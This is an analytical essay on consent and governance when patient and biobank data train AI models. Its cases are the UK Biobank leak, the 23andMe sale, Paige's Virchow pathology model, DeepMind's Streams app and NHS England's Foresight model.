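On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Staff found more than 160 suspicious listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one advertised records on all 500,000.

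The data came through Chinese hospitals with approved projects, not from a hack of UK Biobank. The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital said that a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export data and had put them up for sale. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of a temporary employee. The source of the remaining listing is less clear. Its screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital got from the seller had been supplied to a different project, led from Shanghai. UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya, Tongji, Chao-Yang and Chao-Yang's partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital.

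The records had no names or addresses. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that Ian Murray, the technology minister, told Parliament they could include age, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measures from biological samples. The headline of The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* overstates the breach, since the committee found tables of health data and researchers could never download the whole genome sequences. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. That belief depends heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, however, and a contractor for the charity obtained participants' records from one listing.

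The data got out even though, since 2024, most researchers have had to work on UK Biobank's online platform, which blocks downloads of the original files. Researchers could still take out their results, and no one checked whether those files contained participants' records. A larger weakness dates from before the change, when about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data. About 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted data after their contracts ended.

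Careless researchers had already exposed some records. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, 80 legal notices in the second half of 2025 to have its data removed. A *Guardian* reporter then found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses using only a month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank notes that this volunteer cooperated, and says it knows of no case in which an outsider identified someone without such help. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who traced a neighbor's psychiatric history would have little reason to report it.

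#### The inquiry and the ethics approval

The government asked UK Biobank to suspend access, and the platform closed on April 23. In June, the Oversight Committee concluded that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" to police researchers and had taken too long to contact participants, many of whom learned of the breach from the news. The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations, which include checking every file that leaves the platform, auditing the deletion of old downloads and reviewing how researchers get access.

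The committee was not independent. According to UK Biobank, its members were three of the charity's own trustees and two external members of its information governance committee, helped by an outside security expert. The charity's top lawyer served as secretary. In March, before the listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential had complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that promised safeguards were "undermined in practice". The committee's findings on unchecked exports and unconfirmed deletions largely support this complaint.

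UK Biobank's ethics approval dated from April 2021 and was due for review in April 2026, the month of the breach. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) said that the charity had asked for and received a six-month extension, which would have run until October. The authority, which oversees research ethics committees in the UK, was also investigating whether there had been a serious breach of the approval. The outcomes of the renewal and the investigation were still unclear in early December. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists conditions for reopening that include outside assurance about security and the consent of the bodies that supply health records, but not a new ethics opinion.

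Rory Collins, the chief executive, had planned to reopen the platform in stages from September, with downloads of results blocked at first, and promised every project six extra months (Collins, *UKB-RAP*, 2026). On October 22, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), he announced that a security firm had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for the government and health-data bodies. By December the reopening was close or under way. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about the "staged reopening" at a meeting on December 16.

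By May 22, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals, fewer than four for every 10,000 people it could contact. The insurance stories had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about Chinese researchers' access had led to 166. These low numbers suggest that most participants still support the project, or at least do not mind enough to leave. They are weaker evidence that participants approve of every user, because a volunteer who objects only to insurers has to leave the study to say so.

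### 23andMe and a change of owner

23andMe's customers paid for a test of their ancestry or health risks, and about 80 percent separately agreed to take part in research. An outside ethics committee reviewed the research program, and participants let the company study their genetic data and survey answers without their names. The company asked for a further consent to share individual-level data with outside researchers. Its terms of service gave customers no rights in any product from the research.

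In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe and became its exclusive partner for finding drug targets in the data. In 2023, GSK paid another $20 million for a one-year, non-exclusive license. Both deals fell within the uses described in the consent forms, though customers interested in their ancestry may not have expected them.

In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy while holding data on about 15 million customers. The company had told customers in its privacy statement that it could transfer their personal information in a bankruptcy or sale, and that the statement would still apply to the transferred information. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission urged that any buyer be bound by the company's promises. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's express consent before selling genetic data.

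Regeneron, a drug company, first won the auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up, then outbid it with $305 million. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale in June 2025 without requiring new consent. 23andMe would move the data into a subsidiary that TTAM would then buy, and Walsh found this structure compatible with state genetic privacy laws. Some states, including California, still disagreed.

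The old consent did bind the buyer, since TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's existing privacy policies and to honor customers' rights to delete their data and leave the research. But those duties were part of a negotiated sale, which the judge approved partly because of this particular buyer's promises. Customers could not choose who would hold their data next. They could only delete their accounts, and about 1.9 million of them, or about 13 percent, had asked to do so by June 2025. That is a far higher rate than at UK Biobank, but the comparison is rough because 23andMe's customers had bought a product, had been through a large hack in 2023, and had heard state attorneys general publicly advise them to delete their data.

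### How people feel about companies

In surveys, many people who welcome research are uneasy about companies profiting from it. *Encouraging Participation And Transparency In Biobank Research* (Spector-Bagdady et al., 2018) reports a nationally representative survey of American adults on the commercial use of biospecimens. Sixty-seven percent wanted clear notice of such use, but only 23 percent were comfortable with it. Sixty-two percent thought any profits should go only to further research.

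In *Public opinion about the importance of privacy in biobank research* (2009), Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 4,659 American adults about a proposed biobank. Ninety-two percent said they would let academic researchers use the data, and 75 percent would let industry researchers use it. The two surveys were nine years apart and used different questions, but together they suggest that people who sign a consent form with a commercial clause often tolerate commercial use without being comfortable with it.

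People seem to object more to commercial use of their data than to AI. Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care Data*, surveyed 408 patients at a British teaching hospital. Eighty-seven percent supported AI research on health data at a university, provided that it dealt with concerns about privacy and consent. Seventy-eight percent were comfortable sharing their data with the National Health Service and 66 percent with universities, but only 26 percent with commercial organizations such as technology companies. One hospital's patients cannot represent the public, but a gap that wide is a reason not to treat agreement to academic AI research as agreement to a company's product.

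### Whether broad consent is real consent

The case for broad consent starts from the fact that people often choose to let others decide for them. The philosopher Mark Sheehan argues in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011) that this choice can be autonomous. A volunteer who trusts UK Biobank to pick worthwhile studies has made such a choice, and rejecting it would not obviously show the volunteer more respect. Asking again for each study would also mean contacting hundreds of thousands of people about thousands of projects, and many do not want to be asked. In the survey by Kaufman and colleagues, 48 percent preferred to consent once to all research approved by an oversight panel, while 42 percent wanted to decide on each project.

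Björn Hofmann's *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009) gives the opposing view. Informed consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to, and the broader the consent, the less there is to understand. Using the term "informed consent" for both specific and nearly unlimited permission gives the latter undeserved authority. Nobody who joined UK Biobank in 2006 could have weighed the risk that a generative model would reproduce their medical record.

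Sheehan and others who defend broad consent can reply that the volunteers did not need to foresee it, because they had handed that judgment to an institution. This is a good reply, but it makes the consent only as strong as the institution's judgment. In *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?*, Hansson and colleagues (2006) defended broad consent on the condition that data are handled safely, donors can withdraw and new studies undergo ethics review. UK Biobank's consent plausibly covers a drug company's search for new treatments, because volunteers were told about such research and UK Biobank reviews each project. The consent gives much weaker support for insurance scoring, or for a model that a company licenses to customers UK Biobank never vets.

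AI makes withdrawal the hardest condition to honor. A volunteer can stop UK Biobank from supplying their data to future studies, but the biobank's AI guidance does not require a company to retrain a model that used the data, or recall the copies it has licensed, when the volunteer withdraws.

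## A cancer hospital's slide archive and Paige

Unlike UK Biobank's volunteers, who knew they were joining a research project, patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a nonprofit hospital in New York, had tissue taken to find out whether they had cancer. A pathologist examined a thin, stained slice of the tissue on a glass slide, and the hospital kept the slide. Over decades the archive grew to 25 million slides, and in 2018 it became the main advantage of Paige, a company that trains AI to find cancer.

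### The license

Paige.AI, now called Paige, launched in February 2018 with $25 million in venture capital and exclusive rights to the archive. ProPublica, which investigated the deal that year with *The New York Times*, reported that three hospital insiders had founded the company: David Klimstra, who chaired the pathology department; Thomas Fuchs, who ran the computational pathology laboratory; and Norman Selby, who sat on the board's executive committee. Three other board members invested. The hospital got about 9 percent of the company in return for an eight-year license, according to the New York State Science and Technology Law Center's *Should Board Members be Prohibited from Investing in or Holding Board Positions*.

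Hospital officials acknowledged they had not sought an independent valuation of the archive or invited competing bids. Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, said the hospital had relied on some of the investors to set a value, with guidance from hedge fund leaders on the board. He also said a law firm had called the arrangement a good deal. Federal law doesn't specifically require an appraisal or bids, but a charity that deals with its own insiders must be able to show that it did not favor them. Marcus Owens, who once ran the IRS division that oversees charities, found it "awfully coincidental" that the people who controlled the archive ended up with exclusive use of it.

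The hospital's pathologists were angry too, and some had learned of the deal online. They thought it unfair that the founders held shares in a company that depended on 60 years of the department's work, and they questioned using patients' data for profit without their knowledge. Marc Rosenblum, a former department chairman, answered Klimstra's email about the company with a mock fight song pledging loyalty to Paige. He told reporters that he wanted credit and openness, not money.

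In its defense, the hospital said that the technology needed more money than any one hospital could supply, and that outside investors had not wanted the risk. "We were desperate," Beattie said. In a public statement, Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the slides themselves never left the hospital, that people with a stake in Paige could not take part in the hospital's decisions about the company, and that it would spend any revenue from its shares on research. Klimstra said he would give up his stake. The hospital later barred board members from investing in new companies that grew out of its work, but the New York State Science and Technology Law Center notes that the ban did not affect Paige.

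Klimstra told colleagues that the hospital had refused two requests from Google for access to the slides, although Beattie denied that there were ever serious talks. Even if Beattie was right, the defense has a weak point, because a failed search for startup investors does not show what a rival would have paid for the slides.

### What the patients had agreed to

Steven Petrow, a journalist, was treated for cancer at the hospital in 1984. In *Who owns your medical data?*, Petrow (2018) quotes the hospital's surgical consent form from that time. It let the hospital use a patient's tissues and organs "in any way that advances medical science", including to develop products in which the patient claimed no financial interest. Patients who signed it had therefore agreed to commercial products, at least on paper, but Petrow was so frightened that he barely read his. He said he would gladly have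 agreed if someone had asked him directly, but he objected that one company had exclusive access to the slides when other researchers might also have found cures with them.

Petrow asked Roger Wilson, who chaired the hospital's ethics committee, whether patients could strike out clauses they disliked. Wilson thought this would cause errors, because staff would have to track which parts each patient had allowed. That worry is fair for tissue in an operating room but less persuasive for digital images, since a database can record each patient's answer and withhold the files of those who refused. A doctor's duty under *Moore v. Regents* to disclose financial interests would not have helped most of these patients even in California, because doctors had removed most of the tissue before Paige existed.

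Gregory Raskin, the hospital's vice president of technology development, told ProPublica that 30 to 40 percent of patients typically do not consent to share their data. Klimstra told the pathologists that an ethics committee had approved the project, and that the hospital would strip all personal health information from the images and notes of patients who had not consented. But Memorial Sloan Kettering said in its statement that all the images and diagnostic data that went to Paige lacked identifiers. If both accounts are right, refusing consent made little or no difference to what the company received.

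### How Virchow learned from the slides

Each of Paige's first products looked for cancer in one kind of tissue and was trained on slides that came with a diagnosis. The company then built Virchow, a foundation model, meaning a model trained on a very large dataset and then adapted to many tasks. *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection* (Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team trained Virchow on 1,488,550 slide images from 119,629 of the hospital's patients. Most of the team worked at Paige or Microsoft.

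Scanned slides are too large to train on whole, so the researchers cut them into small tiles and kept the ones with tissue covering at least a quarter of their area, about 13 billion in all. They drew 2 billion of these at random for training.

Virchow learned by self-supervised training, in which the training task comes from the images themselves, on tiles that nobody had labeled as cancerous or healthy. Two versions of the same network, called the student and the teacher, each turn the same tile into a list of numbers. The student gets altered versions of the tile, with some parts hidden. The training program compares the two lists and adjusts the student's parameters to bring its output closer to the teacher's. The teacher changes more slowly, as a running average of past versions of the student. Because the student has to match the teacher's output while seeing only part of the tile,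 it comes to encode regular features of tissue, such as the look of different cell types.

The finished Virchow model has 632 million parameters and converts any tile into 2,560 numbers, called an embedding. It does not diagnose anything by itself, so the researchers trained a second, smaller network to detect cancer by combining the embeddings from a whole specimen. They used the hospital's pathology reports to identify which training specimens contained cancer.

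They tested the detector on 6,142 specimens covering 16 types of cancer, about half of them from other institutions. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random specimen with cancer above a random one without, was 0.950. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUC for seven rare cancers was 0.937, although it fell to 0.875 for cervical cancer and 0.841 for bone cancer. Of the missed cancers that a pathologist reviewed, 45 percent were in specimens with only tiny areas of tumor, but 26 percent were missed for no clear reason.

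A model like Virchow is commercially appealing because a company that has one needs far fewer labeled examples for each new product. Paige's existing prostate product, which was trained on 66,713 labeled tissue blocks, detected prostate cancer with an AUC of 0.995. The new detector scored lower, at 0.980, but was trained on only 2,829 labeled prostate samples. The researchers also used Virchow to predict nine genetic or molecular features of tumors from ordinary slides. It outperformed rival models on seven, but the datasets were too small to show that the lead was real.

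This flexibility makes it harder to say what a patient agreed to. A slide that the hospital made to diagnose one man's prostate cancer may now help detect bone cancer in someone else, or predict a mutation that nobody was looking for at the time.

### Why ethics review was "not applicable"

Vorontsov and colleagues write that ethics committee review "was not applicable" to their research. US rules allow this through a series of steps:

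1. The hospital made the slides to diagnose patients, so nobody had to approach a patient for the study.
2. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets a hospital use patient information for its own "health care operations" without asking. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) includes creating de-identified data among those operations.
3. HIPAA's privacy rule stops applying once the hospital has properly removed the identifiers. According to the text of the rule that the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces, the protection returns if someone re-identifies the data.
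4. As with the nameless meal records in the diet app example, a study whose researchers cannot readily tell whose slides they have involves no human subjects under the Common Rule, so it needs no ethics committee review. OHRP's *Guidance on Research Involving Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens* extends this to coded records, provided that nobody collected them for that study through contact with living people.

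The New York State Science and Technology Law Center quotes OHRP's answer to almost the same question. If a hospital's pathology department gives a researcher leftover biopsy tissue without identifying the patients, OHRP says, the researcher is not conducting human subjects research. The Common Rule might not have applied to a privately funded company study anyway.

Jodi Daniel, a lawyer who helped write HIPAA, has expressed doubt about the second step. She said in an NPR story carried by KCRW that using patients' information to develop a product for sale "might not be a 'health care operation'". This is a good objection to giving a company identifiable records. It is weaker here because the hospital needs the provision only to remove identifying information from the records, and the product is developed after HIPAA has stopped applying.

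The ethics approval that Klimstra mentioned in 2018 may be consistent with the paper. A committee may have approved the hospital's part of the project, such as scanning the slides and sending the images, while Paige's later study needed no approval. In that case, the committee would have reviewed the project years before anyone published a description of Virchow.

The researchers write in the paper that, "to the best of our knowledge", every patient whose data the hospital transferred had "consented to or otherwise agreed to" its Notice of Privacy Practices or a "substantially similar notice, waiver or consent". Agreeing to such a notice is much less than consenting to the research. US hospitals have to give patients a privacy notice and try to get a signature confirming receipt, but patients do not negotiate its terms. Someone could refuse to share data for research and still count as having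 agreed to the notice.

Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Notice of Privacy Practices* (2023) tells patients that the hospital may use their de-identified information for "any lawful purpose", including commercial products. The later version (Memorial Sloan Kettering, 2025) has the same clause. Patients with older slides may have received a notice with different wording. In both versions, the hospital promises that it will not sell identifiable information without written permission and that patients who give written permission can withdraw it, but neither promise covers de-identified data.

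### Leaving out the people who refused

Suppose the hospital had withheld the slides of everyone who did not consent, and that Raskin's figure of 30 to 40 percent held for Virchow's patients. Between about 36,000 and 48,000 of the 119,629 people would have been excluded. If they had an average number of slides each, Paige would have lost between 447,000 and 595,000 images and still had at least 893,000.

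Leaving people out would probably have lowered the model's AUC by less than 0.01. Vorontsov and colleagues found that cancer detection improved with more training tiles, but that the gains appeared to diminish. This is only a rough guide, because the four models they compared also differed in size and design. Virchow scored 0.950, and UNI, the next best, scored 0.940. The researchers report that earlier pathology models had trained on no more than 400,000 slides, less than half of what Paige would have had left. UNI was also a smaller model than Virchow, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

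Paige would not have had to shorten the training either. Without 40 percent of the tiles, nearly 8 billion would have remained, and the training used only 2 billion, so the model would have been trained on as much tissue but from fewer people.

A difference of 0.01 still matters in a hospital. With both detectors set to catch 95 percent of cancers, the one built on Virchow correctly cleared 72.5 percent of cancer-free specimens and the one built on UNI cleared 68.9 percent. The UNI detector therefore raised 36 more false alarms per 1,000 cancer-free specimens. The difference could also be larger for rare cancers, where each patient is a larger share of the examples. Virchow's lead over UNI on bone cancer was 0.028, almost three times its overall lead.

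The refusal rate is the least certain number in this calculation. Raskin was describing the hospital's patients in general in 2018, not the people whose slides trained Virchow. Some of those who "do not consent" may never have answered the question, and might have agreed if someone had explained it to them. The calculation also assumes that people who refuse are like everyone else. If older patients or members of a particular ethnic group refused more often, leaving out those who refused could bias the data and make the detector less accurate for that group. The hospital could check for this by comparing the ages and diagnoses of patients who consented and those who refused before it released any images.

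On these numbers, Paige could probably have respected the refusals and still built a useful model. It is much less certain that the model would have been good enough for the rarest cancers.

### The products and the sale

In September 2021, before Virchow, the FDA (2021) authorized Paige Prostate, which marks the area of a prostate biopsy image most likely to contain cancer so that a pathologist can look again. The FDA relied on a study in which 16 pathologists each read 527 slide images with and without the software. With the software, their detection of cancer on individual images improved by 7.3 percent on average, and their reading of benign images did not get worse. The study did not measure the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which usually depend on several biopsies.

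Paige had raised more than $220 million by 2021. In August 2025 Tempus, a Chicago company that sells genetic tests and medical data, bought it for $81.25 million, mostly in stock. According to MedTech Dive, this was less than 40 percent of the funding Paige had disclosed. If the hospital had still owned 9 percent, its share would have been about $7.3 million, or 29 cents for each slide in the archive. Later investors had probably reduced its stake. The license also gave the pathology department money for research.

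The low price supports Beattie's claim that the venture was risky, and it makes the founders' shares look like less of a bargain. But it does not show that the hospital set a fair price in 2018, when nobody knew how the company would do.

When it bought Paige, Tempus acquired a dataset of almost 7 million slide images with clinical and molecular data. Its chief executive, Eric Lefkofsky, said the data would help it build the largest foundation model in oncology. Fierce Biotech's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* describes the slides and clinical data as licensed from Memorial Sloan Kettering. An eight-year license from 2017 or 2018 would have been close to expiring, unless the parties had extended it. When 23andMe was sold, a judge reviewed the sale and customers could delete their accounts first, but the patients whose slides Paige used had no accounts to delete.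 Most of them probably never heard about the sale.

Tempus has continued to build on the data. In January 2026 it launched Paige Predict, which estimates from a slide image how likely a tumor is to have any of 123 biomarkers and molecular pathways. When a sample is too small for genetic sequencing, doctors can use the product to decide which tests to run on the remaining tissue. Tempus (2026) says it built Paige Predict with de-identified data on more than 200,000 patients and Paige's foundation model, which it says was trained on three million slides. That is about twice as many as Virchow was trained on.

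In August 2026 Tempus announced that *Nature Medicine* had published its study of PRISM2, a pathology model it developed with Microsoft researchers. The announcement, reproduced in Goodpaster's *Tempus Study Published in Nature Medicine Demonstrates Best-in-Class Performance of PRISM2* (2026), describes uses from detecting cancer to predicting how patients will fare. A month later the equipment maker Leica Biosystems added two Paige products to its online store (Imaging Technology News, *Leica Biosystems Adds Pathology Products to Aperio AI Store*, 2026).

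### Whether a withdrawal could reach the model

If one of the 119,629 patients now wrote to the hospital to withdraw, the first problem would be finding their images. Vorontsov and colleagues write that unique patient identifiers were "completely removed" from the dataset. Removing them made consent unnecessary, but it also means that Paige presumably cannot tell which slides are whose, so withdrawing is very hard.

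Deleting the images would not change the model. An average patient supplied about 17,000 of the 2 billion tiles used in training, and each batch of tiles slightly altered the same parameters as every other batch, so no part of the model comes from one patient alone. The sure way to remove a patient's influence is to retrain the model without that patient's slides and then rebuild any products based on it. Researchers are developing methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these have removed all of a patient's influence.

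Removing one patient in 119,629 would probably leave a retrained model working almost exactly like the old one, so Paige's owner could object that retraining is pointless. Virchow is also less likely than a generative model to reveal anything about a patient, since it outputs embeddings rather than pictures. But the owner could make the same objection to each withdrawal in turn, even if 40 percent of the patients eventually asked to leave. Patients may also have reasons to withdraw other than preventing measurable harm, such as not wanting to contribute to a company's product.

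Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models, but they did so because the companies had obtained data wrongly, not because one person had changed their mind.

A more realistic duty would be to leave the patient out of the next model. Paige trained Virchow on about 1.5 million slides, and other models on 2.3 million and three million. Each time a company trains a new model, it could drop the slides of patients who had withdrawn, at little extra cost. Someone would need to know which slides those were, but US rules let a hospital replace names with codes and keep the key to itself. The data can still count as de-identified for the company that receives them. The hospital would also have to write the duty into the license, in terms that bind a later buyer of Paige such as Tempus.

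## Patient records at the Royal Free and in Foresight

Paige could train on a New York hospital's slides without asking patients because the hospital had removed their names. English law puts more weight on why someone shares a record. Doctors owe patients a duty of confidentiality, and data protection law adds purpose limitation. Two English projects ended in disputes over purpose. London's Royal Free hospital sent identifiable records to a company building an app. Foresight, an academic model that never became a commercial product, raised the narrower problem of how far a research purpose can be extended.

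### Streams and the claim of direct care

In September 2015 the Royal Free agreed to share records with DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought the year before. The two were developing Streams, a phone app that warns doctors when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden and often dangerous loss of kidney function. Streams used a standard NHS formula rather than AI. The formula compares the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a new blood test with the patient's earlier results. To test the app, the hospital gave DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, going back five years.

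The hospital and DeepMind called this direct care rather than research. Research would normally have needed ethics review and either consent or special legal permission to use confidential records. Direct care is the treatment of a patient by the people looking after them, and English doctors can usually assume that a patient who accepts treatment also agrees to let others involved in it see the relevant records. For example, patients don't sign a form before laboratory staff see their name on a blood sample.

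The claim had some merit, because any former patient might come back with failing kidneys, the formula needs old results, and an app that raises false alarms or misses real cases could hurt people. But during the tests no doctor was using Streams to treat anyone, and many of the 1.6 million patients would never need it. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, concluded that the hospital had shared the records to test the app and so could not rely on patients' implied consent to direct care. That seems right, because testing whether software works is closer to research than to treatment, even if the software will later help doctors treat people.

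The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated for a year and ruled in July 2017 that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", according to The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, found that patients would not reasonably have expected this use, and that the hospital had not told them enough about it or shown that a test needed so many records.

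The ICO ruled against the hospital, not DeepMind. The law firm Allen & Overy stressed that the hospital was the data controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and that DeepMind was only a processor working for it. The ICO imposed no fine, and Allen & Overy doubted that the failure was serious enough for one. Instead, the hospital signed an undertaking to put things right, and Streams could go on using the data in the meantime. Doctors had started using the app by then, so switching it off might have harmed patients. Still, the improper test had helped to produce a working product, which the remedy left in place.

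DeepMind had promised never to connect patients' data to Google's accounts or services. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the team moved in 2019 under new contracts with the hospitals. The Royal Free remained the data controller, so Google gained no right to use the records for its own purposes. But DeepMind's separation from Google may have reassured some patients, and nobody asked them before it ended. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire the Streams app.

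### Why the Prismall lawsuit failed

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million. He dropped his initial data protection claim after the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that people could not get damages under the old Data Protection Act merely for losing control of their data. He then claimed misuse of private information, a civil wrong for which loss of control alone can justify damages.

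English procedure lets one person sue for a whole group without each member joining, but only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. A court could not examine 1.6 million medical histories individually, so Prismall asked only for the minimum that every member would be owed. The whole case therefore depended on the member with the weakest claim.

In May 2023 Mrs Justice Heather Williams considered a hypothetical class member who had gone to the hospital once, whose record contained little sensitive information, and who had suffered no distress. She found that such a patient had no realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than trivial damages, and ended the case before trial. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. It accepted that medical information is normally private, but said that some entries are too trivial to qualify and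 that some patients have already made their treatment public. Since not every class member had a viable claim, they did not share the same interest.

Neither court decided whether DeepMind had misused the records. A patient whose file showed an HIV diagnosis had a much better claim than the group did, but would have had to bring it alone, probably at a cost far above any award. The same reasoning makes it harder to bring a group claim of this kind over AI training data. The more people a company collects data about, the more likely it is that some of them have no claim, and one such person is enough to defeat a case that relies only on what every member has in common.

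### How Foresight predicts the next event

Foresight began at King's College London. *Foresight* (2022) describes an early version that was trained on the records of two London NHS trusts, one of them a large mental health provider, and on a public dataset of American intensive care patients. Much of the material was free text written by doctors, so the researchers first used software to pick out the medical concepts.

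The national version used records that were already coded. Suppose a woman's record lists a diabetes diagnosis, a new prescription, a Covid vaccination and a hospital admission, in that order. The researchers turn each event into a token, the unit that a language model processes, so her history becomes something like a sentence. During training, the model receives the first few tokens and assigns a probability to every event that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the event that actually happened. To forecast further ahead, the model can add a likely event to the history and predict again.

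Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight was based on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Meta got no patient data. The training set covered 57 million people and over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, or about 175 events per person, from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The researchers called the data "broad but shallow" because it included no clinicians' notes, blood test results or scans.

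Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but could not see the data, the model or its outputs. Public and charitable research bodies funded Foresight, and nobody licensed it to a company.

### What the pandemic rules allowed

Some of the 10 billion events came from GPs, the family doctors who hold the fullest record of most people's health. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is the legal controller of its patients' records. The practice's partners are responsible for how they share those records.

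The practices had shared these records because of Covid-19. Regulations from 2002 allow organizations to use confidential patient information in defined circumstances without breaching the duty of confidentiality. The National Data Guardian's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025) lists public health and medical research among these circumstances, with safeguards and approvals. In 2020 the government used emergency powers to collect coded GP records from across England for planning and research on the pandemic. Researchers could use the records without asking patients, but only for Covid purposes.

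Patients had limited ways to refuse. Anyone who had registered an opt-out with their own practice stayed out of the collection. A separate national opt-out, which over three million people have taken up, did not apply to pandemic work. In a July complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the campaign group medConfidential pointed out that if Foresight was not really a pandemic project, NHS England had no such reason to set the national opt-outs aside.

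It is hard to say whether Foresight was Covid research. The official register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, calls it a model "of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic" and starts from the real pandemic problem of finding vulnerable people early enough to vaccinate them first. Earlier models had each addressed a single question, such as a hospital patient's risk of dying from Covid. A model of everything that happened to patients could address many, including the pandemic's indirect effects on other illnesses.

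A model that learns 40,000 types of event to study Covid also learns to predict heart attacks in people who never had Covid. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) acknowledges that the work was "currently restricted to COVID-related research", but it also mentions the prospect of preventive care "at scale" and says the researchers were exploring how to widen the model's scope. A reviewer can compare the question in an ordinary statistical study with the permitted purpose, but a foundation model's training is the same whether the purpose is narrow or general. A limit on purpose therefore has to control what people later ask the model to do.

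### The doctors' objection

King's announced the national project on May 7, 2025. Within about four weeks, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners had asked NHS England to stop it. The committee said nobody had told it that GP data collected for Covid research was training an AI model. It also asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, said GPs wanted to be sure no one was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

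NHS England agreed to pause Foresight while its data protection officer investigated. It told Digital Health News (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025) that a data sharing agreement with a group of researchers covered the work, and that a GP advisory group had reviewed it.

Both sides could be telling the truth. The agreement dated from 2020 and covered a broad program on Covid and heart disease. Minutes quoted by medConfidential show the GP group discussed it in June 2020 and July 2021. By the time Foresight started in 2023, the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), was approving individual projects through its own board. Members of the public took part in that process, but medConfidential found no sign in the published minutes that the GP group or NHS England's independent data advisers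 had ever considered an AI model.

The doctors had reviewed a program, and someone else had decided that a foundation model fell within its scope. UK Biobank's volunteers also leave such decisions to an institution, but these patients had not volunteered, and the doctors who might have spoken for them did not know that a decision was needed.

The committee's objection carried weight because GP practices were themselves data controllers and had supplied the data on a stated condition. The Royal Free's patients had no such protection, because the hospital that made the deal was also the controller of their records. But the GPs acted only after the researchers had trained several versions of Foresight, including one on the full dataset.

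### Anonymous data in a locked room

NHS England's defense relied on two safeguards. It had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, and it kept the records and the model inside its Secure Data Environment, a computer system that only approved researchers could use. NHS staff had to check any results before they left the system. UK Biobank had no such check when its volunteers' records leaked.

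NHS England usually described the data as "de-identified", but its public register labeled such data "anonymised", according to medConfidential. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also called the data "anonymised" in the King's announcement. The difference matters because purpose limitation applies only to personal data. But each person's events remained linked under a code, and the ICO's guidance treats such coded data as personal. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children. The combination of her children's birth dates is almost certainly unique, so anyone who knows them could find her record and read every other diagnosis in it.

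The secure environment makes that much less likely, since an approved researcher would have to go looking and break the rules. This is a strong reason to worry less about a leak, but it doesn't address the GPs' question of whether NHS England had permission for this use at all, because a researcher can breach a Covid-only condition even if every record stays inside the environment.

Taking the model out of the secure environment where it was trained could also be a problem, because large models sometimes memorize parts of their training data. According to medConfidential, the team had not assessed how to prove that Foresight had not done so.

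### Where the review stands

Foresight was still on hold more than a year after NHS England paused it, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. In June 2025 NHS England also ended the arrangement that had let the Data Science Centre approve projects, and sent those still pending to its independent advisers. medConfidential says the advisers at first declined to support most of them. They later warned NHS England to check that any changes to eight of the projects stayed within the Covid rules.

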